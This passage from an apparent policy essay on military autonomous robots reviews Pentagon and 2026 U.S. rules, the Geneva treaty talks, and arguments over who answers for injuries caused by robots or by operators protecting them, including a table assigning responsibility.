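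It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. No part of the department had yet triggered the full review when officials were preparing the 2023 rewrite, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials told the GAO that weapons projects using AI do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines.

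On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September, but on 16 September *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version as the Pentagon's rule.

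In the defence act for 2026, Congress requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive, as AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* explains. A Senate committee's draft of the next act would write into law requirements for human judgement, a way to shut weapons off and records of how they select targets, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

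The Pentagon has also lost many of the people who could have checked robots in service. In December 2023 it issued a department-wide policy on preventing and responding to civilian harm (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*). A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to study past incidents and advise commands. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the centre and the headquarters office that worked on the policy, although Congress had required such a centre by law. In June 2026, Gallego asked what civilian-harm staff covered autonomous weapons. A commander may now have to find his own staff to collect complaints and compare gates.

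#### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. The expert group negotiating a text had until a treaty review conference in November 2026 to finish. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Instead of that ban, the draft that negotiators brought into 2026 relied on human judgement and control, and on limits such as where and for how long a weapon may operate.

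States still disagree even about "human control". Forty-two of them called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, while Britain prefers "appropriate human oversight". When the talks resumed in March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called for urgent safeguards. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its products in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had just rejected that refusal, so an army's supplier may not be able to impose restraint either.

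The Red Cross's ban would come closest to protecting the man at the antenna. No robot could fire at him on its own, whatever he was doing to it. But the operator could still use the same robot to fire at him, because the ban covers only weapons that select their own targets. The ban would also stop an autonomous rescue robot from shooting a gunman to save its patient.

None of these reviews and proposals contains a general rule that soldiers must hold fire when only a machine is in danger. Article 36 has that effect for civilians whom the law already protects, and the Red Cross's ban would have it for autonomous guns. An army that wants a general rule has to write it into its own orders and designs.

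### Who answers for harm and for standing by

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a killing by a truly autonomous weapon. Its designers may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, the commander did not make the choice, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow thought that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He considered the reply that a commander accepts the risk of using them, as with artillery that may miss, but thought it unfair to blame the commander for actions he could not control.

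The reply is stronger if the army has tested the robot and written down its limits. An officer who sends a robot with a known injury rate to a busy gate cannot predict whom it will hurt, but he can estimate how many injuries it will cause, so he can fairly be held responsible for deciding that the job was worth them. Retter's demand that somebody accept responsibility before a rescue robot enters service rests on a similar idea. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software.

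But naming a person in advance does not give that person control. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Oliverio reports, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could notice a wrong recommendation in time. An operator who has two seconds to accept or reject a target can be blamed for the decision but has little control over it. The ethicist Jovana Davidovic told Small Wars Journal (2026) that developers' decisions affect outcomes more as a system becomes more autonomous, which is a reason to move part of the responsibility to them.

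Different people should therefore answer for different errors:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The brakes or software fail, and the robot injures someone | The designer and the official who certified the robot |
| The robot injures someone in conditions that nobody tested | The commander who sent it there |
| An operator shoots a man to save the machine | The operator, and any superior who ignored earlier cases |
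| A robot obeys a non-harm rule while a gunman kills its patient | The official who set the rule, and the commander who gave the patient no other protection |
| A robot may defend its patient but fails to recognise the attack | The designer and the official who certified the robot |
| An operator may defend a patient but holds fire | The operator, judged on what he could see at the time |

Those responsible for an error will seldom go to prison. War crimes generally require intent, so a genuine accident is not one. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent his subordinates' crimes, but a robot cannot commit a crime. American designers have further protection under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is usually not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them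 and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

For most injured people, the state's responsibility therefore matters more than any individual's. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable for compensation where it breaks the law. Robots will injure many people without any law being broken, so an army should also promise to pay for those injuries. If a robot crushes a shopkeeper's foot, the shopkeeper should be paid without having to find out whether the scanner or the map was at fault.

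Standing by is different because the gunman kills the patient, not the army. The gunman's guilt does not excuse the official who knew a non-harm rule would sometimes have this result. That official should sign the rule and an estimate of the deaths it will allow, and explain both to the soldiers who will ride on the robot. Soldiers who know the robot will not defend them can ask for an escort or another route.

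If the army investigates only injuries its robots cause, officers will hold fire too often, as some may have done at Ganjgal. If it punishes every failure to protect, operators will shoot at men with pipes under their coats. Investigators need the same evidence for both kinds of error. A robot that records its shots should also record every shot its software or operator refused, why, and what happened to the people nearby over the next few minutes.
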